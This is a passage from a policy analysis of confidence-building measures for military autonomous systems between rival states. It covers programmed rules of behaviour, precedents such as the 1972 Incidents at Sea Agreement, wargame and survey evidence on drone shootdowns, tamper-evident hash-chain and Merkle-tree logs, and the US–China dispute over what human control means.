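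Because the signature would tie each message to the owner's key, a third party could no longer fake an incursion by someone else's drone, and the owner would find it hard to deny later that the drone was its own. Lying would also become a little riskier, because each false "control lost" message would remain as signed evidence. The signature would not prove that control was really lost, or that the drone was running the software version the owner had described. It would also not help against the deliberate intruders in the worked example, since they have a valid key.

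Signed broadcasts would also have weaknesses. An enemy could record a real message and replay it elsewhere, so the signed part must include the time and position. An enemy could also capture a drone and extract its key, so each drone would need its own key and a quick way to cancel it. Jamming would still block the message. The broadcast would also reveal the drone's location to everyone, including people who wanted to shoot it down, just as a digital emblem could point criminals towards a hospital with weak defences. That would be reason enough for an owner to leave the transmitter off during a secret mission.

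## Rules of behaviour programmed into autonomous systems

If a state published the route its drones take home after losing contact with their operators, a neighbour could check a drone's "control lost" message against its radar track. The 2021 CNAS report by Horowitz and Scharre makes a similar case for rules of behaviour in general. Other states cannot read an autonomous system's code, but they can check whether it follows a rule about visible behaviour. They could check that it stays two miles from other ships, for example, but not that it avoids provocation.

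Horowitz and Scharre also explain why machines need such rules more than officers do. An officer can follow a vague order, such as to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but an autonomous system follows its programmed instructions even after the situation has made them senseless. Civilian and military craft already use some of the rules below, but no two rival states are known to have agreed to program any of them into their forces.

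### Passing distance and right of way

Under COLREGS, when two powered vessels cross, the one that has the other on its right must give way, act early and keep "well clear". The regulations leave the distance to the sailor's judgement, but software needs a specific number. It tracks the other ship by radar, calculates from both courses how close they will pass and when, and turns if the gap will be smaller than a set limit. The US military built Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship launched in 2016, to follow COLREGS in this way. Standards for large civil drones in the United States set the limit at about 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically.

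An observer sees a radar track that turns at a predictable range. Jamming satellite navigation does little harm here, because the calculation uses the other ship's position relative to the vessel's own radar. Jamming the radar or dazzling the cameras is more serious, and the safest rule is then to slow down or stop.

### Geographic limits

A geofence is a boundary stored as map coordinates. Software compares the vehicle's position with the boundary many times a second and turns the vehicle back before it crosses. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's small civilian drones, for years sold models with software that blocked flights near airports. In January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings, which shows how easily a manufacturer can remove a geofence.

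A neighbouring state can see whether a drone stays out of an area if both sides agree on the area's boundary. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran published coordinates that put the drone inside Iranian airspace, and the United States published coordinates that put it outside. Horowitz and Scharre expect exclusion zones to be hardest to agree on where they are most needed, because a state that keeps its forces out may seem to be giving up its claim. An article in War on the Rocks suggests a smaller step, in which either military could announce areas where uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed during a crisis. Outsiders could see weapons carried externally but not a missile in an internal bay.

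Geofences are vulnerable to jamming because they depend on an accurate position. The usual fallback is inertial navigation, which calculates position by adding up every movement since the last reliable fix, so its errors grow with time. A good aircraft unit drifts by about one nautical mile an hour, and the cheap units in small drones drift much faster. After six hours without satellites, the aircraft unit could be six nautical miles off, enough for the drone to cross the border despite a fence set five nautical miles inside it. The owner therefore has to set the fence back by the drift rate multiplied by the longest time the drone may fly without a fix. False satellite signals are worse because the software would treat the wrong position as correct and steer the drone across the border.

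### Holding fire

Horowitz and Scharre also describe a "shoot-second posture", in which an autonomous system fires only after being fired on. A state could announce this posture on its own. If every state adopted it, none of their autonomous systems would start a fight, and the announcement would also discourage attacks on these systems.

A shoot-second rule keeps a weapon locked in software until its sensors indicate an attack. Programmers must decide what counts as an attack, and a warning shot, a ramming or a laser shone at a camera are all hard cases. The other rules are attractive because outsiders can check them, but CNAS lists this one among the things that outsiders cannot readily check. A rival would learn that a promise to shoot second was false only when the machine fired.

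Sensor errors also weaken the promise. Suppose a system mistakes something harmless for an attack once in 10,000 encounters, and two fleets, each using such a system, meet 2,000 times a year. With 4,000 chances for a mistake, the probability of at least one wrongful shot in a year is about 33 per cent. The other side's system would then return fire, as its own rule required. Jamming and decoys would raise the error rate, and losing the control link would prevent a person from intervening. US policy already requires designers of semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that a weapon that loses contact does not choose new targets by itself.

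Holding fire is also dangerous in a sea battle. CNAS notes that in the missile age the side that makes the first effective attack tends to win. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of First World War submarines, which had to surface to obey the old rules for stopping merchant ships. Surfacing made them easy targets, and navies soon abandoned the rules.

### A known action when the link fails

Before launch, operators of most large drones choose what the aircraft will do if it loses its control link. It may circle at a set point, fly home along a stored route, land, or carry on with its mission. If the owner has published the choice, a neighbouring state can check on radar whether the drone follows it.

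A vehicle programmed to return home when its links are jammed can make little use of its stored route if satellite navigation is jammed too. A boat can stop its engines and a small helicopter can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, and the best it can do may be to hold a compass heading away from the border. The rule also conflicts with a main reason for buying autonomous systems, their ability to keep working when an enemy jams their links. Horowitz and Scharre warn that leaders may be unable to recall such machines after a ceasefire, comparing this with the Battle of New Orleans, which was fought in 1815 because news of the peace treaty had not arrived. The rule therefore suits peacetime, and few armed forces would keep it in a war.

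### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The main precedent for rules of behaviour agreed between rivals is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which covered crewed ships. Five years earlier, in May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required the two navies' warships to stay clear of each other's formations, though it set no minimum distance. It also forbade them to aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships or to shine searchlights at their bridges. Each side had to announce dangerous exercises in advance, and officers of the two navies met every year to review complaints.

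According to CNAS, the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Relations between Washington and Moscow were already improving in 1972, which may explain part of the reduction, but the annual meetings continued after relations worsened again. The breaches were mostly deliberate. Soviet ships pushed against American ones in the 1980s, most famously in February 1988, when two of them deliberately bumped the USS Yorktown and the USS Caron off Crimea. The American ships were asserting a right of passage through waters that Moscow claimed.

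Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model, covering mainly ships and aircraft. States would write down how their autonomous systems behave when they meet, share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult each other after incidents. The rules need not be legally binding. Ideally they would be self-enforcing, like the ban on refusing to take prisoners, which armies have reason to obey because enemies who cannot surrender will fight to the death. A Chinese officer, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, had also cited the 1972 agreement as an example in 2020 when he called for confidence-building measures on military AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a later article in the Texas National Security Review, suggests building the autonomous incidents agreement, which is still a proposal, on US–China talks about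 maritime incidents and presents it mainly as a forum for sharing information.

Captains obeyed the 1972 rules partly because a collision could kill them and partly because they would have to answer for it. Software has neither motive, which weakens the analogy. But every copy behaves alike, so a complaint at an annual meeting could lead to an update that corrects the whole fleet.

### Agreements that assume a crew

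China and the United States have agreed rules for military encounters in a 2014 memorandum, a 2015 supplement on aircraft, and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which many Pacific navies adopted in 2014. All three were written for captains and pilots. Under the law of the sea, a warship must have a crew under military discipline. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, explains that the 2014 memorandum relies on this definition and so appears to leave out uncrewed vessels.

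War on the Rocks points out that the memorandum tells captains not to shine lasers at the other side's personnel but does not mention blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its controls. The memorandum also bars each side from boarding or salvaging the other's military vessels without consent, but this protection may not cover uncrewed vessels. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew lifted an American underwater drone out of the sea off the Philippines and kept it for five days. The aircraft supplement gives little guidance on how two uncrewed aircraft should avoid each other. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* observes that some existing rules require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping a lookout on duty.

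The United States could close part of the gap alone by declaring that it will apply the existing agreements to its uncrewed craft. CNAS recommends doing this first, then negotiating small amendments with China and later a fuller agreement. War on the Rocks acknowledges that such a declaration could make China more suspicious. The existing agreements have not stopped Chinese warships from making dangerous approaches to American ones, so extending them to drones would carry over their weaknesses.

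### A patrol ship meets an uncrewed boat

Suppose an uncrewed boat is heading north at 12 knots. A patrol ship 4.2 nautical miles to the north-east is heading west at the same speed. If neither turns, they will collide in 15 minutes. The boat has the ship on its right, so it must give way.

Without an agreed rule, a ship's captain doesn't know what the software on an approaching uncrewed boat will do. If nobody answers the radio, the boat might be surveying the seabed, have lost contact with its operator, or be carrying explosives, like the boats Ukraine has used against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. If the two vessels are one nautical mile apart and closing at 17 knots, the captain has about three and a half minutes before impact.

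Suppose both states have published a rule that an uncrewed boat on a collision course turns at least 60 degrees to the right no later than 12 minutes before impact. The boat turns on time and passes behind the ship with about 1.7 miles to spare. The captain sees the rule work and has no reason to go to battle stations.

The rule also makes holding course stronger evidence that a boat is hostile. Suppose 1 boat in 100 is hostile, and hostile boats turn 20 per cent of the time to avoid suspicion. If half of all harmless boats turn early enough without a rule, a boat that fails to turn has only a 1.6 per cent chance of being hostile. If 98 per cent of harmless boats turn under the rule, the chance rises to 29 per cent. That is a good reason to sound the alarm but not to fire, since about seven in ten of these boats would be harmless boats that had malfunctioned. An agreement would therefore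 need a second rule for a boat that cannot keep the first, such as stopping and showing its lights. The boat's log could help to settle any dispute afterwards.

### The CNAS exercise

CNAS tested its proposals in a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which players act out a crisis, and published its conclusions in 2024. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, designed and ran the exercise with Thomas Shugart, the retired submarine commander who led the CNAS study. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had many uncrewed systems in the area. According to Founders Pledge, the organisers divided the players into groups and asked each to imagine how the crisis would unfold depending on which measures the two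 countries had adopted beforehand.

One conclusion was that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses or cheats. Shugart told Breaking Defense that they would give up little by doing so, because American engineers would probably program the systems that way regardless, and that predictable American machines would at least remove one source of confusion.

Rules of behaviour programmed into autonomous systems may fail in a full crisis. One or both sides might set them aside, because uncrewed systems are then useful for the acts the rules restrict. A leader who wants to show resolve can harass or shoot down a drone without killing anyone. CNAS calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a step between doing nothing and attacking people.

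The exercise provides modest evidence. Founders Pledge lists American officials, officers, academics and staff of AI companies among the participants, along with international diplomats, but no Chinese officials. The players had also spent part of the workshop discussing the draft that the exercise tested. Founders Pledge helped fund the project with a $100,000 grant and advice that led to another $100,000 donation.

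### Experiments on the loss of drones

Research on how people react when an opponent destroys a drone provides better evidence for the half-rung. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games with 28 players who had military experience, in teams of three to five. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four randomly chosen teams lost a Predator drone, and the other three lost a crewed plane and the four people aboard.

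All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, flights farther from the border, fighter escorts or a show of force. Seven games is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If losing a crew made no difference and three teams were always going to choose strikes, the probability that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Two real shootdowns fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Moscow publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

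A larger survey from 2016 found the same pattern among Americans but raises doubts about whether it holds in other countries. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* asked respondents whether, after losing one of their own aircraft, they would support shooting down the next enemy aircraft, crewed or not. Among 259 members of the American public, 23 per cent agreed if the loss was a drone and 64 per cent if it was a crewed plane. The 656 people recruited for their expertise answered much like the public. Among 263 Indian respondents, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, and support for escalation after the loss of a drone was much higher than among Americans. The American and Indian public samples came from an online marketplace for paid tasks and were not representative of either population.

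The survey also shows how drones could make incidents more frequent. About 52 per cent of the American public sample would send a drone into disputed territory, while roughly 42 per cent would send a crewed plane. Similarly, 72 per cent would shoot down a rival's drone, but only 45 per cent would shoot down a crewed plane. If these shares were the probabilities that governments would act, sending a drone would lead to escalation in about 9 of 100 disputes (0.52 × 0.72 × 0.23) and sending a crewed plane in about 12 (0.42 × 0.45 × 0.64). Escalation is almost three times as likely after the shootdown of a crewed plane as after that of a drone, but over the whole sequence it is only 1.4 times as likely. If a country sent drones into disputes 50 per cent more often, this advantage would disappear. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk, reports that Lin-Greenberg describes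 this as a moral hazard, with more confrontations of lower intensity.

These studies concern deliberate attacks on remotely piloted aircraft. An autonomous weapon that kills foreign sailors by mistake is a different case, because people die and their government must decide whether anyone intended it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people would want to retaliate against the state that owned the weapon. Existing survey experiments on accidents cover other questions. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with Americans on trust, support for using force and how much they blame drone operators for mistakes that kill civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which found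 that information about targeting risks affects support for the weapons similarly across countries.

### Probing and suspension

Known rules are easy to exploit. A captain who knows that an uncrewed boat always gives way to a ship on its right could force it out of a strait by repeatedly approaching from that side. An opponent who knows that a drone returns home when it loses contact could drive it away by jamming its signal.

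Publishing a rule gives away less than it seems to, because rivals already provoke each other's systems to see how they respond. A state can announce that its boats turn 12 minutes before an expected collision without revealing how far their sensors reach or what would fool them. The rule can also include a limit, such as having a boat stop where it is after the third forced turn in an hour. If a rival exploited the rule by forcing turns, this would be visible, and the state could raise it at an annual meeting. Such rules work less well in disputed waters, where a state loses something it cares about if its boats always give way. States will probably exempt these waters, although the rules would be most useful there.

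Any government can also switch the rules off with a software update, and no one outside would know until the next encounter. CNAS nevertheless recommends an explicit right to suspend the rules at any time, except for a proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft. Without that right, a navy that fears being slower to shoot would not sign. Announcing a suspension also warns the rival to keep its distance, but in a crisis the announcement may look like preparation for an attack. Silent suspension is worse, because a rival that still trusts the rule will sail closer than it should. Daily use of the rules offers some protection, because if hundreds of boats have kept the same distance for years, a change in many of them at once will show on radar, perhaps days before anything happens.

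### The Black Sea collision

In March 2023, two Russian fighter jets dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and flew across its path. One of them hit the drone's propeller, and the American operators brought the damaged drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and complained that the drone had entered a zone Moscow had declared for its war in Ukraine. The Russian defence minister then gave the pilots awards.

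According to War on the Rocks, these manoeuvres would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Extending the agreement to uncrewed aircraft would have made them a formal breach, but it would hardly have stopped pilots whose government rewarded them. Rules in the drone's software could not have helped either, because human pilots did the dangerous flying. It is unclear whether the pilot meant to touch the propeller, but the harassment was plainly intentional. The United States protested, published video from the drone and resumed its flights without retaliating, much as Lin-Greenberg's teams would have advised.

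Rules can still limit the damage when a state chooses a confrontation. India and China agreed in 1996 and 2005 to restrain their troops along their disputed border. In June 2020, soldiers there fought a battle that killed at least 20 Indians, but both sides mostly followed the rule against firearms and used fists and clubs. CNAS believes this may have kept the death toll down.

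## Tamper-evident logs of what a system did

When an uncrewed boat breaks a published rule, a neighbour's radar shows the breach but not its cause. A sensor may have failed, an operator may have ordered the manoeuvre, or an update may have changed how the software behaves. The boat's records could identify the cause, but the owner keeps them and could have edited them. If the boat keeps a tamper-evident log, the owner can still alter an entry, but another state can detect the change.

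### What a useful log holds

Suppose a patrol drone crosses a border and its owner blames a fault. A useful log would record, for each second of the flight, the time, the drone's position, its sensor readings, the state of the control link, the version of the AI model running, the model's recommendation and any order a person gave. If the model recommended a turn towards the border and nobody overrode it, the fault lay in the software or its inputs. If the model recommended turning back and a person ordered the drone onwards, the crossing was deliberate.

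If the log records the sensor readings and the exact model version, engineers can replay the flight and see whether the software makes the same mistake again. Some models give different answers to identical inputs, so the log must also include any random settings the software used. The owner can store video separately because it takes up far more space than the other data.

Decision-support software needs similar records. In the Chinese ship incident, a log of the analyst's queries would show within minutes whether the chatbot fetched the secret material itself or the analyst typed it in.

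### Hashes, chains and deposits

The basic tool is a hash, a short value computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. Cryptographers designed it so that nobody can feasibly make two files with the same hash or work backwards from a hash to the file.

Hashing each record separately would reveal an altered record but not a missing one. The software therefore links the records in a chain:

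*new link = hash of (previous link + hash of new record)*

Each link in the chain is a hash computed from one record and the previous link, so changing or removing record 500 changes link 500 and every later link. But an owner who controls the whole log could alter record 500 and recalculate the later links in seconds, so a rival can't rely on a chain that stays on the owner's computers. The owner has to hand over the latest link before anyone knows which records will matter. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the American company Bellcore, proposed chaining the time stamps of documents in this way. The company Surety later printed a hash every week in The New York Times, where no one could change it afterward.

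A state could deposit its latest link with the rival, a neutral third party or both. Depositing the same link with both stops it from showing them different histories. The owner can still rewrite anything recorded since the last deposit, so hourly deposits would limit rewriting to the past hour's records. Deposits should follow a fixed timetable, because making them only after missions would reveal when the missions took place.

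A deposited hash may also leak information if the record behind it has few possible values. Suppose a record holds only the second of the day and whether a person gave an order. There are 172,800 possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in under a second and find the match. A state can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and revealing that number only when it opens the record.

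### Proving one record out of a million

A drone that writes one log entry a second produces 1,048,576 entries in about 12 days. If the log is a simple hash chain, showing that the first entry belongs to the chain would require the drone's owner to supply the hashes of all the later entries, about 33.6 million bytes. A Merkle tree, which the American computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, requires far less data for the same proof.

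With eight records, the software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing until the four resulting hashes become two, then one, called the root. The owner deposits only the root. To prove later that record 3 belongs to the log, the owner hands over the record, the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The other state hashes record 3, combines the result with the three hashes in turn and checks whether it arrives at the deposited root, without seeing the other seven records.

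Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A dishonest owner could put two records for the same second into the tree and later reveal whichever one suited them. Giving each second one fixed position prevents this, because the path from a record to the root shows the record's position. If the owner had to reveal an empty position, the missing record would be visible.

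Companies that issue the certificates identifying websites record them in public logs built on Merkle trees. In 2015, Google used these logs to discover that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. The scheme works partly because major browsers reject certificates that are missing from the logs. A weapon can fire without logging the shot unless its designers prevent it, and few commanders would accept a weapon that a broken recorder could disable.

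### Sealed records of who fired

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes how to apply such seals to weapons. It was written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want a treaty against autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack afterwards, because inspectors could not realistically prove that a remotely controlled weapon had no autonomous mode.

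For each attack, the control station would save the video and data shown to the operator, the commands, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. It would also save codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, which might be stored in physical keys needed to operate the weapon. The state would keep this record itself. A "glass box", with hardware and software open to inspection, would store only the record's hash and the time of the command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect these entries and check the boxes for tampering.

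A second glass box on the weapon would log when the weapon fired, and the control station would send that box the hash and time stamp right after the command. If the command came before the shot and the hash reached the weapon, inspectors would know that the weapon was in contact with that station. In a dispute, the state would release the record, and the organisation would check it against the hash.

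Altmann (2024) updated the scheme in *Verification Is Possible*. The organisation would request records after some months, for attacks chosen at random or when it had doubts. A weapon that destroys itself on impact would send its data to the control station just before the attack. Until a treaty exists, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes as a confidence-building measure. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. The scheme is still a proposal, and he acknowledges that it needs testing and that nobody has systematically studied how states might cheat.

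Cheating has probably become easier since 2013, because software can now generate convincing video of hands on a console. Hashing doesn't expose such a forgery, since it works the same way on fake and genuine recordings. Inspectors could make forgery harder by supplying a random number shortly before each recording and having the control station include it, so that nobody could prepare the whole record in advance.

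A stolen database of hashes would reveal how often each control station fired and when it was busiest, because each entry carries a time stamp. Gubrud and Altmann therefore go too far in claiming that it would reveal nothing useful. Depositing one Merkle root a day would hide this information, but it would also prevent inspectors from counting the attacks.

### Recorders already in use

Some cars already have recorders that show whether a person or the software was driving. A United Nations regulation adopted in 2020 requires cars with automated lane-keeping to record when the software took over, when it asked the driver to take back control and when the driver did so. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on the flight recorder, which would store a robot's sensor data and the reasons for its decisions. Both are meant for accidents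 in which an investigator has legal authority over the owner, so they provide little evidence about how such logs would work between rival states.

The 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes shows both the use and the limits of records between hostile states. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system, which was highly automated but not AI in today's sense, had recorded it climbing along a civil air route. The Navy's inquiry relied on the tapes, and the Pentagon published a censored version of the report about seven weeks later. The tapes exposed an American error that nobody outside the Navy could have proved so clearly. They did not show why trained people had misread their screens, which the inquiry blamed largely on stress. Iran continued to call the attack deliberate.

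Armed forces publish little about whether they log their use of AI. Altmann writes that they routinely record remotely controlled attacks, but such recordings need not include what an AI model recommended. Reuters reported that Ukraine had collected about two million hours of drone video by the end of 2024, partly to train AI. One of the US Defense Department's principles for AI calls for "auditable" methods and data sources, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), compiled by American experts in an unofficial dialogue with China. This is a policy and doesn't show that the department keeps logs. Marijan's *Trust by Design?* (2025) recommends that armed forces log the use of AI decision-support systems and review the log after incidents. Opening such a log to a rival is still only a proposal.

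### Logs and the 2024 nuclear statement

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes this wording and notes that the AI dialogue and incident channel the two countries agreed to in September 2026 include no verification.

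The promise has since become broader and vaguer. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Xi's words more loosely, as a call to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which operations count as major.

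Gubrud and Altmann's method suits weapons that states fire often, because each attack produces a record to check. For nuclear weapons, the useful records would come from peacetime launch exercises and false alarms, because a record of who ordered a real launch would come too late to matter. Sealed logs of these exercises and false alarms could show that a warning reached a person and that the system waited for an order.

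Even perfect logs would not record a mode the owner had never switched on. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. Logs from ordinary exercises might not reveal such a system, let alone how much of it depended on people.

A nuclear log would also have to begin well before the launch order. A president who personally orders a strike because an AI system has reported a false attack would still satisfy the wording of the 2024 statement. To show how much the system influenced the decision, the log would need to include the warnings, summaries and options on the screen. Those are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, because they would show an attacker whom to kill or deceive, and how quickly. Logs can therefore support a claim about past exercises, but they cannot verify the promise in the 2024 statement.

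### The dispute over human control

A more basic obstacle is that the United States and China have not agreed on what human control means. In September 2026 Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University, called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In his May 2026 paper, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang had urged the two governments to compare their definitions and the measures they take to maintain control. He added that academics still know little about how far armed forces have adopted AI, which makes the term hard to define.

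The phrase has been in dispute since the first United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, argued in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, does not exercise meaningful control. Under the Brookings glossary's definition, operators must make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and the weapon's testing and the operators' training must make control effective.

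The American government, however, rejects the term "human control". Its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which vary with the weapon and the mission. In March 2026 its delegation in Geneva refused the term and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Lieber Institute, *Human Responsibility Retained*, 2026). The draft text under negotiation there uses a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, 2025).

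China readily uses the phrase "human control" but would ban very few autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) explains that a 2022 Chinese paper treats a weapon as unacceptable only if it meets all five of its criteria, which are that the weapon is lethal, allows no human intervention, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and evolves beyond control. A weapon that picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it would fall outside the ban.

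Suppose a drone's software recommends a vehicle as a target. The operator sees a label and a confidence score but no video, approves after eight seconds, and could have stopped the attack at any time. Even with a complete, undisputed log, whether a human was in control depends on how control is defined, and so does what the log needed to record.

| Definition of human control | What the log must hold | The eight-second approval |
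|---|---|---|
| A person gives the order | The command, its time and the operator's identity | Passes |
| A person can stop the system | The state of the control link and evidence that the stop command works | Passes |
| The level of judgement suits the mission | The above, plus the mission orders and rules of engagement | Depends on the mission |
| The operator has enough information to judge the attack lawful | Everything on the operator's screen, plus testing and training records | Probably fails |
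| The commander judges without relying on the machine's assessment | The raw sensor images and evidence that the commander saw them | Fails |

Gubrud and Altmann favoured the strictest of these definitions. The two governments would have to agree on one before building the recorders, because nobody can recover data that a machine never saved. If a state logged only commands and its rival later asked what the operator had seen, even an honest state could not answer. The definition could be provisional, and the two sides could agree to record enough data to meet the stricter reading.

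The Geneva talks are unlikely to provide a definition soon. In November 2026 the parties to the convention agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

### What a log cannot show

A log contains only what its owner's equipment recorded. Reserving an entry for every second exposes gaps in one drone's log, but it doesn't expose another drone that has no recorder. Outside evidence can reveal some of these omissions. If a state is attacked and the attacker's deposited records contain no matching entry, something is wrong with the log. This check doesn't work for an attack that nobody noticed or a system that never fired.

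A log also cannot show that its sensor readings were accurate. In the 2019 dispute over where Iran shot down an American drone, a sealed log would have proved that the published American coordinates were the ones the drone had recorded at the time. That would have ruled out later editing, but not a navigation error or a false satellite signal. Independent instruments help, because a forger has to make the satellite receiver, the inertial unit and the camera give false readings that agree. A neighbouring state's radar is better still, because the drone's owner does not control it. The recorder could also run doctored software, a problem that attestation is meant to address.

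Judgement is the hardest thing to log. According to press reports from Gaza, Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender, often only to confirm that the target was male. Marijan cautions that Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how typical this was. If the reports are right, a log would show a genuine human approval for every strike without showing whether the officer had exercised judgement.

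The times in a log can show that an officer had too little time for careful judgement. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target approves 180 an hour, and an inspector who saw that rate for a whole shift would reasonably doubt that anyone had weighed the evidence. Altmann suggests similar warning signs, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could have controlled. A state could defeat this test by making its officers wait a minute before approving each target, but the wait would also give them time to think.

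### Evidence that arrives late

An air-defence crew may have minutes to decide whether to fire, and Altmann expects states to release their records months after an attack. Logs can therefore do little to prevent the first shot. They are more useful in the days after it, when a government is deciding whether to retaliate and the other side insists the attack was a mistake.

In March 2022, an Indian missile strayed into Pakistan, and India blamed a malfunction. With a sealed log, India could have sent the launch records with that explanation, and Pakistan could have checked within seconds that they matched a hash deposited before the launch became a dispute. The proof of a single record is small enough to send with an incident message over any hotline. The delay would come from officials deciding what they could safely release, so states would need to choose in advance what to send. This might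 include position, link status and the last command, for the ten minutes before the incident.

### The security cost of opening a log

Sharing a log with a rival carries the same risk as sharing a system's code. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, warns that too much openness about how a military AI system works could show opponents how to poison its data or interfere with it. Armed forces therefore favour transparency towards their own operators and rarely extend it to rivals. A few dozen records showing how confident the software was at different distances would help an enemy estimate when the software misses a target. Raw video would also give the enemy training data for its own AI.

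Owners can limit what they reveal by hashing each part of a record separately. If a record has eight parts, such as position, time and sensor image, a small hash tree inside it adds three hashes to the proof. A state could then reveal only the position, with a proof of 23 hashes (736 bytes), and keep the image secret. Delaying disclosure also helps, though software that stays in service for years may still have a weakness that an old record reveals.

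A third party could read the full record and report only whether it supported the owner's account. Marijan suggests that the International Committee of the Red Cross or academic consortia could host information that states report voluntarily about their military AI. A host with access to battlefield records would become an obvious target for spies, and both rivals would have to trust it. Both problems also apply to companies that run logging services for one of the two governments.

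Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for a trusted reader. They let someone prove a fact about data without revealing the data, and some cryptocurrencies already use them. A state could in principle prove that its drone's logged position was at least five miles from the border without disclosing the position. Applying them to military logs is still an idea, and a proof would not show that the sensor had recorded the position correctly.

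A refusal to open a log should worry a rival more if the two states had agreed beforehand to disclose only a few harmless fields. As an invented example, suppose the rival thinks an incident is equally likely to have been accidental or deliberate. If 60 per cent of states would refuse after an accident, to protect secrets, and 95 per cent would refuse after a deliberate act, a refusal raises the probability of a deliberate act only to about 61 per cent. With the agreement in place, perhaps only 10 per cent would still refuse after an accident, and a refusal would raise the probability to about 90 per cent. An agreed, narrow package is therefore more useful than a general promise of openness.

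Jiang proposes investigating incidents with uncrewed systems the way civil air accidents are investigated, with several countries taking part and experts reading the flight recorders. That practice has failed when the state holding the recorders had something to hide. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people aboard, and Moscow said the plane had been spying. Soviet divers found the recorders that autumn, and the government kept them secret for nine years. When international investigators read the tapes in 1993, they concluded that the crew had probably left the autopilot in the wrong setting without noticing.

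## Shared testing of military AI

A neighbouring state that already has the test results can use them during an incident, not just afterwards as with a log, because they show which faults to expect and in what conditions.

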